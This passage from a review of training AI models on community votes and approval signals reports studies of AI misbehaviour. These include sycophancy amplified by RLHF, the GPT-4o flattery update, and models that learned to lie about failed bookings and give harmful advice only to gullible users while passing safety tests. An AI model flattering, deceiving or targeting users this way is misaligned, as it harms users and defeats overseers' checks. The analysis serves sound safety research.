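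The method fails if no candidate resembles anything the community has accepted. In one example, members of an eating disorder forum were discussing pharmacies that mix their own semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, and one member had warned that nobody could guarantee its safety. Of the two machine-written candidates, the method preferred a definition of the keto diet.

### Stories and support

A developer who needs a model for one purpose may do well with one community's signals. Fein and colleagues trained a reward model on votes from r/WritingPrompts, and it predicted votes on human-written stories better than general chatbots did. The researchers also tested it on machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst. When 46 crowdworkers in the United States and Britain compared the two, they chose the story ranked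 best 57% of the time and the one ranked worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rankings did no better than chance. The reward model had learned some preferences that people outside the subreddit share, though a 16-point lead is modest for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories.

Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026), in *LLUMI*, used votes from r/SuicideWatch, a closely moderated forum where people in crisis look for support. They wanted a small model that helps volunteers write better replies and that an organization can run on its own computers, so that sensitive posts don't go to an outside company. They first trained Mistral 7B to imitate well-liked comments. They then used DPO on 4,390 pairs, some of which matched comments from the top 2% of scores with comments from the bottom 15%, and others matched popular comments with the model's own earlier attempts. Crowdworkers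 rated the results from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Original Reddit comment | GPT-5-nano | Vote-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 3.68 | 4.62 | 4.50 |
| Empathy | 2.93 | 4.27 | 4.36 |
| Connection | 2.69 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Practical guidance | 2.28 | 4.39 | 4.04 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.52 | 4.47 |

The model did far better than the community whose votes had trained it. But the raters didn't judge Mistral before it was trained on those votes, so we can't tell from the table how much of its quality came from r/SuicideWatch. The model doesn't seem to have kept the community's voice. On a formality scale from 0 to 1, the Reddit comments averaged 0.53, GPT-5-nano's replies 0.63 and the model's replies 0.98.

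Kim and colleagues then trained the model on another 675 pairs from the crowdworkers' ratings. In a second evaluation, its gap to GPT-5-nano in practical guidance shrank from 0.35 to 0.08. They conclude that votes work best combined with direct human judgments, since an upvote may reflect what feels good to bystanders rather than what helps the person in distress. The crowdworkers were also bystanders, and the study did not follow anyone who received such a reply.

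### Communities with harmful norms

Training on one community's signals is a bad idea if the developer does not want the assistant to share that community's norms. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) trained models on online communities about dieting and body image, then gave the models a psychological test for eating disorders. The models' answers revealed unhealthy beliefs and differed between higher-risk and lower-risk communities. This is useful to researchers who want to find dangerous communities without questioning their members, but a chatbot that gave diet advice based on the same beliefs would be dangerous.

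Pooling dilutes a community's preferences but doesn't remove them. Kumar and colleagues' training data include 2,684 pairs from r/debatealtright, about 1% of their politics pairs, which would have little influence on a pooled model. A model that is given the subreddit's name can learn that forum's preferences separately, and anyone can then elicit them by entering the name. But a developer who keeps communities separate can also find the problem and drop that one forum, which is much harder once the data no longer show which community each vote came from.

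A density-based method counts even a harmful reply as preferred if it is typical. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* acknowledges this and leaves data filters or later safety measures to correct it. The paper advises against using the method across a whole platform, where it could entrench dominant groups and reward coordinated manipulation. It also recommends human supervision for communities that are small, polarized or changing quickly. Kim and colleagues chose r/SuicideWatch partly for its strict moderation, and they warn that votes from a community that rewards abuse would teach a model to be abusive.

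It is sensible to check how a community is moderated, but a community can strictly enforce bad rules, so the developer still needs an outside standard for deciding which of its norms to accept. It seems reasonable to let r/AskHistorians decide how many sources an answer needs, but not to let a dieting forum decide how little a person should eat.

### Members who never agreed

People who vote on a story or comfort a stranger are not volunteering to train an AI model. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* presents its method as a way to avoid the ethical problems of asking vulnerable people to label text, including problems of consent. But the members whose posts supply the signal haven't consented either. The paper says that acceptance in a community is not consent, and recommends consulting members of mental health forums before using such a model and offering a way to opt out where feasible.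 Kim and colleagues removed identifying details and did not release the raw posts, but they describe informed consent only from the crowdworkers who rated the replies.

Kumar and colleagues also warn that a model that links preferences to a named community could help someone infer its members' beliefs and behavior. They add that people often delete old comments, but there may be no way to remove a comment's influence from a model already trained on it.

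For their test set, Fein and colleagues released only story IDs and code for fetching the text from Reddit, so stories that their writers have deleted should no longer be available that way. They asked Reddit what its terms allow but had no answer when they submitted the paper. Their training stories came from an existing public dataset, and other developers can now reuse the pairs for purposes the stories' writers never considered. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, includes some of them in the training data for a reward model that it tests on several kinds of task.

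A developer using a single community's signals could ask permission by writing to its moderators and posting a notice for its members. Doing this for 187 subreddits would be a large project, and for thousands it would hardly be practical. Even in one community, it is unclear who could agree on everyone's behalf. Moderators can speak for the forum's rules, but most members did not choose them, and many of the people who wrote the comments and cast the votes have since left.

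## What happens to a model's behaviour when approval is the reward?

A chatbot trained to earn high scores from a reward model also learns to write things the reward model overrates. If people approve a little too readily of flattery and agreement, the resulting small bias in the scores can make the chatbot strongly inclined to flatter and agree.

### How a slight bias grows

Suppose a language model drafts answers whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, whether or not they flatter the user. The reward model measures quality perfectly but adds half a point for flattery. A flattering draft would then beat a plain one 55% of the time, instead of 50%, so a test on pairs would hardly reveal the bias.

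Now the developer picks the highest-scoring draft of all 100. Plain drafts can't score above 10, so a flattering draft with a quality above 9.5 beats every one of them. The chance that at least one of the ten is that good is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If none is, a flattering draft still wins about a tenth of the time, which brings the total to 46%. More drafts make the bias worse:

| Number of drafts (a tenth of them flattering) | Chance that the winner flatters |
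|---|---|
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The effect is this large because quality has a ceiling. If quality instead follows a bell curve with the same spread, a flattering draft wins the contest among 100 drafts only about one time in seven. The size of the effect depends on how common flattery is among the very highest-scoring drafts.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. (Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.) They show that the same thing happens in RLHF, which under ideal conditions changes the probability of each response as follows:

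new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The constant β sets how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the original model. If flattery adds 0.5 to the reward and is otherwise unrelated to it, training multiplies the odds of a flattering response by exp(0.5β). A model that flattered in 10% of responses before training then does so in 15% if β is 1, 45% if β is 4, and 94% if β is 10.

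Training can make a model agree with a false belief more often even if agreeing scores lower on average than correcting it, provided a few agreeing responses score extremely high. But training changes little if the original model almost never agrees with the belief. Shapira and colleagues also point out that training amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create it, so the bias must come from the preference data. Forum votes are a plausible source, since respondents to the survey of political subreddits said they were more likely to upvote comments they agreed with.

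### Reddit upvotes as a reward

An early experiment took this kind of optimization close to its limit. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 small on 4 million Reddit comments. Their method, ILQL, estimates the reward each possible next word is likely to lead to and raises the probability of words with higher estimates.

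The researchers trained separate models on two rewards, which they never combined. One reward gave 10 points to a comment with a positive score and 0 to one with a negative score. The other gave 0 to an inoffensive comment, −5 to a moderately toxic one and −10 to a toxic one. A classifier trained on real Reddit scores then predicted how the models' comments would score.

| Model | Predicted upvote reward (maximum 10) | Toxicity reward (maximum 0) |
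|---|---|---|
| Imitates Reddit comments | 4.87 | −3.51 |
| Trained on upvotes | 9.83 | −5.00 |
| Trained to avoid toxicity | 9.07 | 0.00 |

Avoiding toxicity lowered predicted approval only slightly, but pursuing approval did not prevent toxicity. The upvote-trained model had almost stopped varying its replies, so this result doesn't show that Reddit's voters like toxic comments. At the weakest setting, its entropy, a measure of how varied its replies are, was 39.11, and its reward was 6.29. At the strongest setting, the reward reached 9.83, but entropy fell to 0.18, equivalent to choosing among about exp(0.18), or 1.2, equally likely replies. The model had probably settled on a few stock replies that the toxicity filter happened to rate as moderately toxic.

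Nobody knows whether Reddit users would have upvoted the model's comments. Snell and colleagues asked people to judge, but the raters couldn't reliably say which comments would get upvotes. The 9.83 is therefore one model's score for another model's output. GPT-2 small is also tiny by current standards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product involved private ratings. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

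The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, such as fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the ratings. The ratings probably contributed, but it isn't clear how much.

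Before release, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to trust the users. The user trial was poorly suited to finding sycophancy because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and so relied on much the same approval that training had rewarded.

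Afterward, OpenAI said it would treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user metrics look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, OpenAI also said it was changing how it used feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### What carries over to public votes

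Thumbs ratings come from individual users rather than a community. A user rates an answer in private, so there are no earlier votes to copy, and the rating doesn't move the answer up a page where others will see it. The user is also the person the answer may flatter, while most forum voters are bystanders who gain nothing when a reply flatters the asker. Training on forum votes therefore gives a model a stronger incentive to flatter the community, by repeating what its members already believe, than to flatter the asker. Accepted answers are closer to thumbs ratings, because the asker chooses them.

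However, the two kinds of signal share their main weaknesses. Both record a quick reaction without the reason for it, and both often come from people who can't check the answer. Optimization also acts on a bias in the same way whichever signal produced it.

### Turning up the weight on approval

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta varied how much approval counted in its chatbot's reward and tested the results on real users. Users can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a message. They do so for about 0.1% of messages, often when ending a conversation on a warm note. The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses to predict which ones would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate of Love reactions.

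They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B. All three had a reward for helpfulness, weighted at 0.7, and one for safety, weighted at 0.3. Only the weight on Love reactions differed, at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

With a weight of 0.1 on the Love reward, users gave 9.7% more Love reactions, and the helpfulness score fell only slightly. With a weight of 0.3, they gave 28% more, but helpfulness fell further. The model became bubblier and began ending messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which invite a heart without improving the answer. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions, partly because users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so the reward model penalized some correct refusals. The paper's introduction says that training maintained helpfulness and safety, which overstates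 these results.

The gain was small in absolute terms. If the usual rate of 0.1% applied, a 28% increase means about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. To get this increase, Meta also changed the tone of the other messages.

### Learning which users to mislead

An average can also hide harm to a minority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. After each round of conversations they used KTO, the training method for individual ratings, and then collected new ratings for the updated model. The conversations covered four situations:

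- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of a chatbot that gave it. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave better ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
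- In political chats, the model learned to agree with users' opinions, however extreme.

These habits appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in nearly all the conversations. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

In the therapy chats, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave harmful answers only to them, while the other 98% got appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

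Some invented approval rates show why training finds this strategy and why a developer might miss it. Suppose that 70% of ordinary users approve of a responsible answer and 10% of a harmful one, while among gameable users the figures are 50% and 90%:

| Strategy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Responsible answers for everyone | 69.6% |
| Harmful answers for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful answers for gameable users only | 70.4% |

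Targeting gives the highest approval, but only by 0.8 points, a difference that would look like a slight, ordinary improvement.

The safeguards did not work reliably. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training set, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy chats. In another attempt, GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

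The researchers decided what the simulated users would approve of, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such answers. They call the advice chats unrealistic for this reason. A model also needs some information about the person who will rate it, and one trained on pooled forum votes has little. A community-conditioned model has more because the community's name indicates what its members like to hear.

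### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied approval from groups. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. They gave the models real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, and instructed them to be truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the majority's choices and, in one variant, also on the reasons the simulated people gave.

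The table shows how often GPT-4o found harmful content before and after training with reasons:

| Content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
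| Encouragement of harmful behavior in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts also became more popular, but they contained less disinformation than before. In Qwen's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose by about 4 cases in 1,024. Those pitches won 50.5% of contests against the original model's, so the added misrepresentation came with almost no gain in persuasiveness.

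In a revised version of the paper, El and Zou repeat the experiment with a second audience, described by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Populism again increased, by an average of 19%, as did misrepresentation, by 18%. Disinformation in campaign messages did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell by 6%. Disinformation in posts rose in only one of the four combinations of model and training method. They conclude that the strength of the effect depends on the audience and the type of harm, which is a more cautious claim than the one in the paper's summary.

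Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They didn't check whether the descriptions were accurate, and the simulated audience couldn't, because it saw only the finished messages. El and Zou suggest that real users who know more might punish invented claims.

### Imitating what is popular

Popularity can also affect a model without serving as a reward, if a developer uses it to choose text for the model to imitate. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pre-training four models on two sets of posts from Twitter (now X). One set contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, and the other contained posts of more than 100 tokens with none of these reactions. Each set had about 1.2 million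 tokens, and every model then received the same brief training in following instructions.

Llama 3 8B correctly answered 57.2% of a set of difficult school science questions after training on the short, popular posts, compared with 72.1% after training on the long, ignored ones. On a test of finding common words in a long text, it scored 52.3% and 83.7% respectively. It gave most of its wrong answers to the science questions without reasoning first.

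Short posts might just teach a model to write short answers, so the researchers also tested length and popularity separately. The difference on the science questions was 10.0 points for posts selected only by length and 16.6 for posts selected only by popularity. Popularity therefore seems to matter independently of length, although length mattered more on the tests with long texts. Even after further training on ten times as many instructions, the model remained 17.3 points below its original level on the science questions.

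Xing and colleagues now call the work a pilot study and limit their conclusions to Twitter. Their comparison also leaves out everything between the most popular 3% of posts and those that nobody reacted to. Even training on the ignored posts lowered the science score by about 5 points from the original 77.2%, so tweets of either kind were poor training material for this model. The study is most relevant to developers who train a model to imitate a forum's top comments, and less relevant to those who use preference pairs, where a model learns from the difference between two replies to the same question.

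### When approval improves a model

Training on votes has also improved models. Qwen's researchers trained a chatbot with a reward model based on Stack Exchange votes, and it got better at code and at following instructions. People rated the replies of LLUMI, a support model trained on votes, well above the Reddit comments it had learned from.

One likely reason is that many Stack Exchange users can test an answer. In the booking experiment, users gave low ratings to an honest error message because they couldn't see that the booking had failed. If they had seen it, they would probably have rated the honest answer higher. Approval can therefore be a useful signal for code but a harmful one for questions where users don't notice a pleasant falsehood.

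Approval wasn't the only influence on Qwen's and Meta's models. Qwen's researchers had fine-tuned their reward model on carefully prepared preference pairs before using it, and Meta's chatbot had separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. A second reward helps only if it is strong enough, as OpenAI found when its primary reward signal lost influence. Meta's results suggest that giving approval a small weight can bring part of the benefit with modest drawbacks.

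Of these explanations, only the effect of the weight was tested by direct comparison, because Meta's three versions differed in nothing else. The other cases differ in model, task and type of feedback. To find out how much it matters that voters can check an answer, researchers could train two copies of a model on ratings of the same programming answers, one using ratings from people who had run the code and the other using ratings from people who had only read it. They would then have to compare the copies by running the code each one writes, because users choosing the copy they prefer would reward the same mistakes again.

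## How can skewed signals be corrected before training?

Training for approval amplifies small biases, so it is better to remove them from the data first. Dividing votes by the number of viewers corrects for unequal exposure, VPO's soft labels limit the influence of close votes, and positive-unlabeled learning accounts for good posts that editors never picked. A score can also mislead because most voters belong to one camp, some raters are careless, or the voters want something the developer doesn't. Most corrections for these problems require a record of who cast each vote.

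### Bridging

Bridging rewards approval from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, a program on X in which volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula that decides which notes the public sees:

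predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm searches for the numbers that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, without being given anyone's politics. Raters who tend to agree end up with similar viewpoint numbers, and in practice negative ones correspond to the left and positive ones to the right. A note's quality number stays low if only one side likes it, because the viewpoints explain those ratings. If both sides like it, viewpoints can't explain that, so the algorithm raises the quality number.

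Suppose six equally lenient people rate two notes. Their ratings of other notes have shown that five have a viewpoint of −1 and one has a viewpoint of 1. The overall mean is 0.5.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note's quality | 0 | 0.3 |

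For note A, the formula predicts 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 on the right. Both match the ratings, so a quality of 0 accounts for its support. For note B, the averages are 0.6 on the left and 1 on the right, and the formula can match them only with a quality of 0.3. A developer would label A the better note if they used total votes, but B if they used bridging.

One person on the right decides this result, which is a good reason to be cautious with so few ratings. The real algorithm penalizes large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy for quality and leniency as for viewpoints. X publishes a note only if its quality reaches 0.40 and its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions. According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, the penalty works like adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. With k ratings, a note therefore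 needs an average of

0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k)

after the algorithm subtracts the overall mean, leniency and viewpoints. The required average is 0.76 with 10 ratings and 0.47 with 50. The overall mean was about 0.17 in 2025, so a "helpful" rating from a neutral rater of average leniency is worth about 0.83. Ten ratings are enough only if nearly all of them are positive.

### How well bridging works

In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users, showing some a misleading post alone and others the post with a note. Notes chosen by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. Republicans found the bridging notes more helpful than the other notes by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by about 3. In a larger survey the following April, bridging notes reduced agreement by 26%.

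The surveys measured whether notes changed people's minds, not whether the notes were true. The usual evidence for accuracy is a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines. It found 97% of them entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). There is good published evidence on vaccines, so the figure may be lower for breaking news.

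Bridging is also slow and leaves most notes unpublished. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Raters agree more easily on some subjects than others. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud but only 12.6% of notes about Ukraine and Russia. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the notes X displayed between November 2022 and July 2024 later disappeared.

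A developer collecting training data can wait for the ratings, so the delay matters less to them than to X's readers. The bigger risk is treating unpublished notes as bad ones. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that failed only the quality threshold. About a third had an average rating high enough that they would have passed with more ratings of the same kind. Of the older notes in that third, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

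Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, and its opposition at least as weak, as that of five notes X has already published, with each side compared separately. On past data, this rule added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X had published. Raters whom X had shown notes at random found 86% of the additions helpful, about the same as for notes that only X's rule published. The new rule makes notes harder to suppress but easier to promote. Five established accounts could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, compared with 4.0% under X's rule.

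In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested X's algorithm on simulated ratings of notes whose true quality they knew. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With realistically sparse ratings, it missed 30% to 40% under favorable conditions and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. A coordinated group making up 20% of raters could suppress nearly all helpful notes with one viewpoint and leave the rest untouched. A much smaller group, about 5% in the worst case, could be enough if the other raters were polarized or rated mostly one side's notes. These results depend on how the researchers modeled raters, but they show that bridging doesn't make a dataset safe from brigading.

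Bridging needs a record of how each person voted on many texts. Public copies of Reddit contain only vote totals, so in most cases only the platform could apply it. A developer who knows which of two groups each voter belongs to can instead use the lower of the two groups' approval rates, a simpler score from *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026). This score is 0 for note A and 0.6 for note B. Neither method corrects for a mistake that both groups share, and a joke that everyone enjoys still scores higher than a useful answer that some people find dull.

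### Training models to write notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using these ratings to train models that write notes, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would judge a draft. The system would calculate a quality score from these predictions and use it as the reward. Humans would still decide which finished notes appear by rating them.

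Li and colleagues warn that a model could learn to write notes that persuade raters on both sides without being accurate, or settle into a bland style that offends nobody. They also warn that AI writers could produce more notes than volunteers can rate. To counter the blandness, they suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research.

The last risk has partly come true. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submitted notes grew by 59% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Total ratings therefore grew by only about 3%.

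Publication can be a misleading training label. In a field test described in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) had an AI system write 1,614 notes on X between November 2025 and January 2026. Raters on the left, in the center and on the right all rated these notes higher on average than human notes on the same posts, yet X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes. The AI notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. A model trained with publication as the label would learn that the human notes were better.

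By June 2026, X's own team was running an AI note writer whose design partly matched the 2025 proposal. Miller and colleagues describe a system that combines a standard Grok model with a version of Grok trained further on what raters had found helpful. It also includes filters that reject weak drafts and a program that deletes notes whose first ratings look bad. The system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X published, while using 22% of the ratings.

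These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how much the training contributed. The evaluation also measures success by raters' verdicts, which can't show whether raters approved persuasive but inaccurate notes.

Tong and colleagues use the same name, reinforcement learning from community feedback, for training on citation counts. Their method has no bridging step and rewards total approval, which the Community Notes formula was designed to avoid.

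### Weighting raters by reliability

Bridging corrects for raters' viewpoints, but not for their carelessness. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how often each rater is wrong without knowing the right answers. The method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority's. It then counts how often each rater disagrees with those answers, gives more weight to raters who rarely disagree, recalculates the answers, and repeats until they stop changing.

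Suppose three people judge whether a comment breaks a rule. Two who are right 60% of the time say it does, and one who is right 95% of the time says it doesn't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the three judged independently, the odds that the comment is acceptable are (0.95/0.05) ÷ (0.6/0.4)², or about 8.4 to 1, so the majority is probably wrong.

The method needs several judgments of the same item and a record of who made them. It suits paid annotation but not most removal logs, where a single moderator decides each case. It also assumes there is a right answer, which is reasonable for a rule against posting phone numbers but not for a choice between two good stories.

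A consistent partisan can also look reliable. If 60 of 100 raters approve of whatever favors their side, the provisional answers will favor that side, and those 60 will then get unusually high accuracy scores. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, therefore combine reliability with bridging. They keep the viewpoint term in X's formula but multiply each note's quality by a number for each rater, which measures how closely that person's ratings follow quality after accounting for viewpoint. Raters with a higher number have more influence on the note's score.

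Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many ratings, their method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of X's formula. Nobody knows the true quality of these notes, so accuracy here means how closely an estimate from a few ratings matches the estimate from many. The method would not correct an error that most raters share.

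X has a cruder safeguard, which excludes raters whose ratings match the algorithm's verdicts less than about two-thirds of the time. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, it worked when few raters deliberately marked down helpful notes. Once about 12% of raters did so consistently, the verdicts shifted and the safeguard no longer excluded those raters.

### Checking the moderators

Slashdot, a technology news site, had users check each other's moderation. It gave ordinary users a few points to raise or lower comments' scores. Other users, known as meta-moderators, judged whether individual decisions were fair, and their verdicts affected who could moderate again. In *Slash(dot) and Burn* (2004), Lampe and Resnick found that moderation by users broadly worked, but that good comments often took a long time to be recognized and moderators often left mistaken decisions uncorrected.

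Meta-moderation can expose a moderator who ignores the community's standards, but not a bias that most of the community shares, because the meta-moderators come from the same community. It also misses violations that nobody reported, unless someone reviews comments that moderators took no action on.

A developer can do a one-time version of this check by having reviewers read random samples of removed and surviving comments. The reviewers see the local rules and the preceding conversation, but not the moderators' decisions. If they would have kept 18 of 200 removed comments, the estimated error rate for removals is 9%, plus or minus about 4 percentage points. Including reviewers from outside the community would help distinguish comments that broke the rules from those that expressed unpopular opinions.

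### Weighting data by its effect on a trusted set

Instead of judging the raters, a developer can judge each preference pair by whether training on it improves the model. This is how Driss and colleagues weighted Chatbot Arena's votes, using a small set of carefully labeled pairs (the trusted set):

1. Every training pair starts with a weight of 1. The reward model minimizes the weighted loss w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ, where ℓ is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for a pair and w is its weight.
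2. After a stretch of training, the method calculates how the model's loss on the trusted set would have changed if each weight had been slightly higher.
3. It raises the weights of pairs that would have lowered the loss and reduces the weights of pairs that would have raised it.
4. Training continues with the new weights, and the cycle repeats over several complete runs.

Besides the human votes, the training data included 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, and a copy of the human pairs relabeled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One of the two trusted sets contained 6,796 science, math and coding pairs labeled by qualified annotators or automatic checks, and the other contained 3,000 votes on expert-level questions. Driss and colleagues tested the reward models on separate pairs from the same two sources.

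Training on the human votes with learned weights instead of equal ones reduced the loss on the science, math and coding test from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that gave every pair a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.693, so the model with equal weights had learned very little about these questions from the votes. Learned weights raised the typical probability given to the correct response from about 52% to 57%, which is useful but far from reliable.

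Weighting undid the damage from the bots in almost all the mixtures of human votes and bot data. Adding 110,000 AI labels to 45,000 human votes improved the model with weighting but made it worse without.

The trusted set can be small. When the researchers reserved 250 of their careful pairs for setting weights and trained on the rest, the model did better than when they trained on all the careful pairs. They could also learn a weighting rule on a model with half a billion parameters and apply it to models with up to 7 billion. But the method can fit the trusted set too closely. In some runs, the loss on the trusted set kept falling while performance on new questions got worse.

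Whose preferences count also depends on who labels the trusted set. In the pooled forum data, the cautious answer wins 7,400 of 10,000 pairs and the blunt one wins the rest. If the trusted set's labelers choose caution 90% of the time, matching them means counting each vote for bluntness as 0.32 of a vote. If they choose caution only 40% of the time, each vote for caution must count as 0.23 of a vote. The forum votes are the same in both cases, and the method provides no way to tell whether the weighting removes errors or overrules the community. Before using it, a developer should decide who labels the trusted set and publish their instructions.

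### Choosing whose judgment counts

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets users choose whose judgments count when they use the model. It starts with a dataset that records who gave each label and which groups they belong to. The model learns to predict each person's judgment separately. The user then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws juries that fit the description, predicts how each member would judge a new text, and takes the median of the juries' average scores.

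Suppose the model predicts that 30% of group A and 70% of group B would call a comment unacceptable. A jury with nine seats for A and three for B would cast an average of 4.8 out of 12 votes against the comment (9 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.7). With the seats reversed, the average would be 7.2, changing the majority verdict. An ordinary model trained on all the labels in effect also uses a jury, made up of whoever labeled the most comments.

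The same approach can work with community signals, as Cura showed by selecting Reddit posts on behalf of chosen members of a community. The reward model proposed for Community Notes would also predict the judgments of different kinds of raters, but it would combine them with a fixed formula instead of letting the user choose.

Jury learning doesn't remove a group's bias, since a jury drawn from a hostile forum will give hostile verdicts. It also needs personal information that vote logs usually lack, and its predictions are likely to be worst for people who have given few labels. A developer who offers a choice of juries still has to decide which ones to allow.

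### An audit for a vote or removal dataset

Screening for suspicious votes should come before any correction for exposure, because that correction can make a single vote on a rarely seen reply count as many. Corrections for length and viewpoint should come after the exposure correction, since a reply's position can make its length or viewpoint look more popular than it is.

| Check | Warning sign | Step to take |
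|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose: have people label 200 random pairs without seeing the scores | They disagree with the recorded label almost half the time | Use another signal or community |
| 2. Coordination: compare results by subject, side and week | One side's success rate suddenly collapses, as in the simulated attack where it fell from 20% to 1% | Remove the affected threads or ask the platform for vote records |
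| 3. Exposure: compare winners' posting times and positions | The earlier or higher-placed reply wins far more than half the pairs | Divide votes by viewers, or keep only pairs that the later reply won |
| 4. Vote counts: count how many votes decide each pair | One or two votes decide many pairs | Soften the labels |
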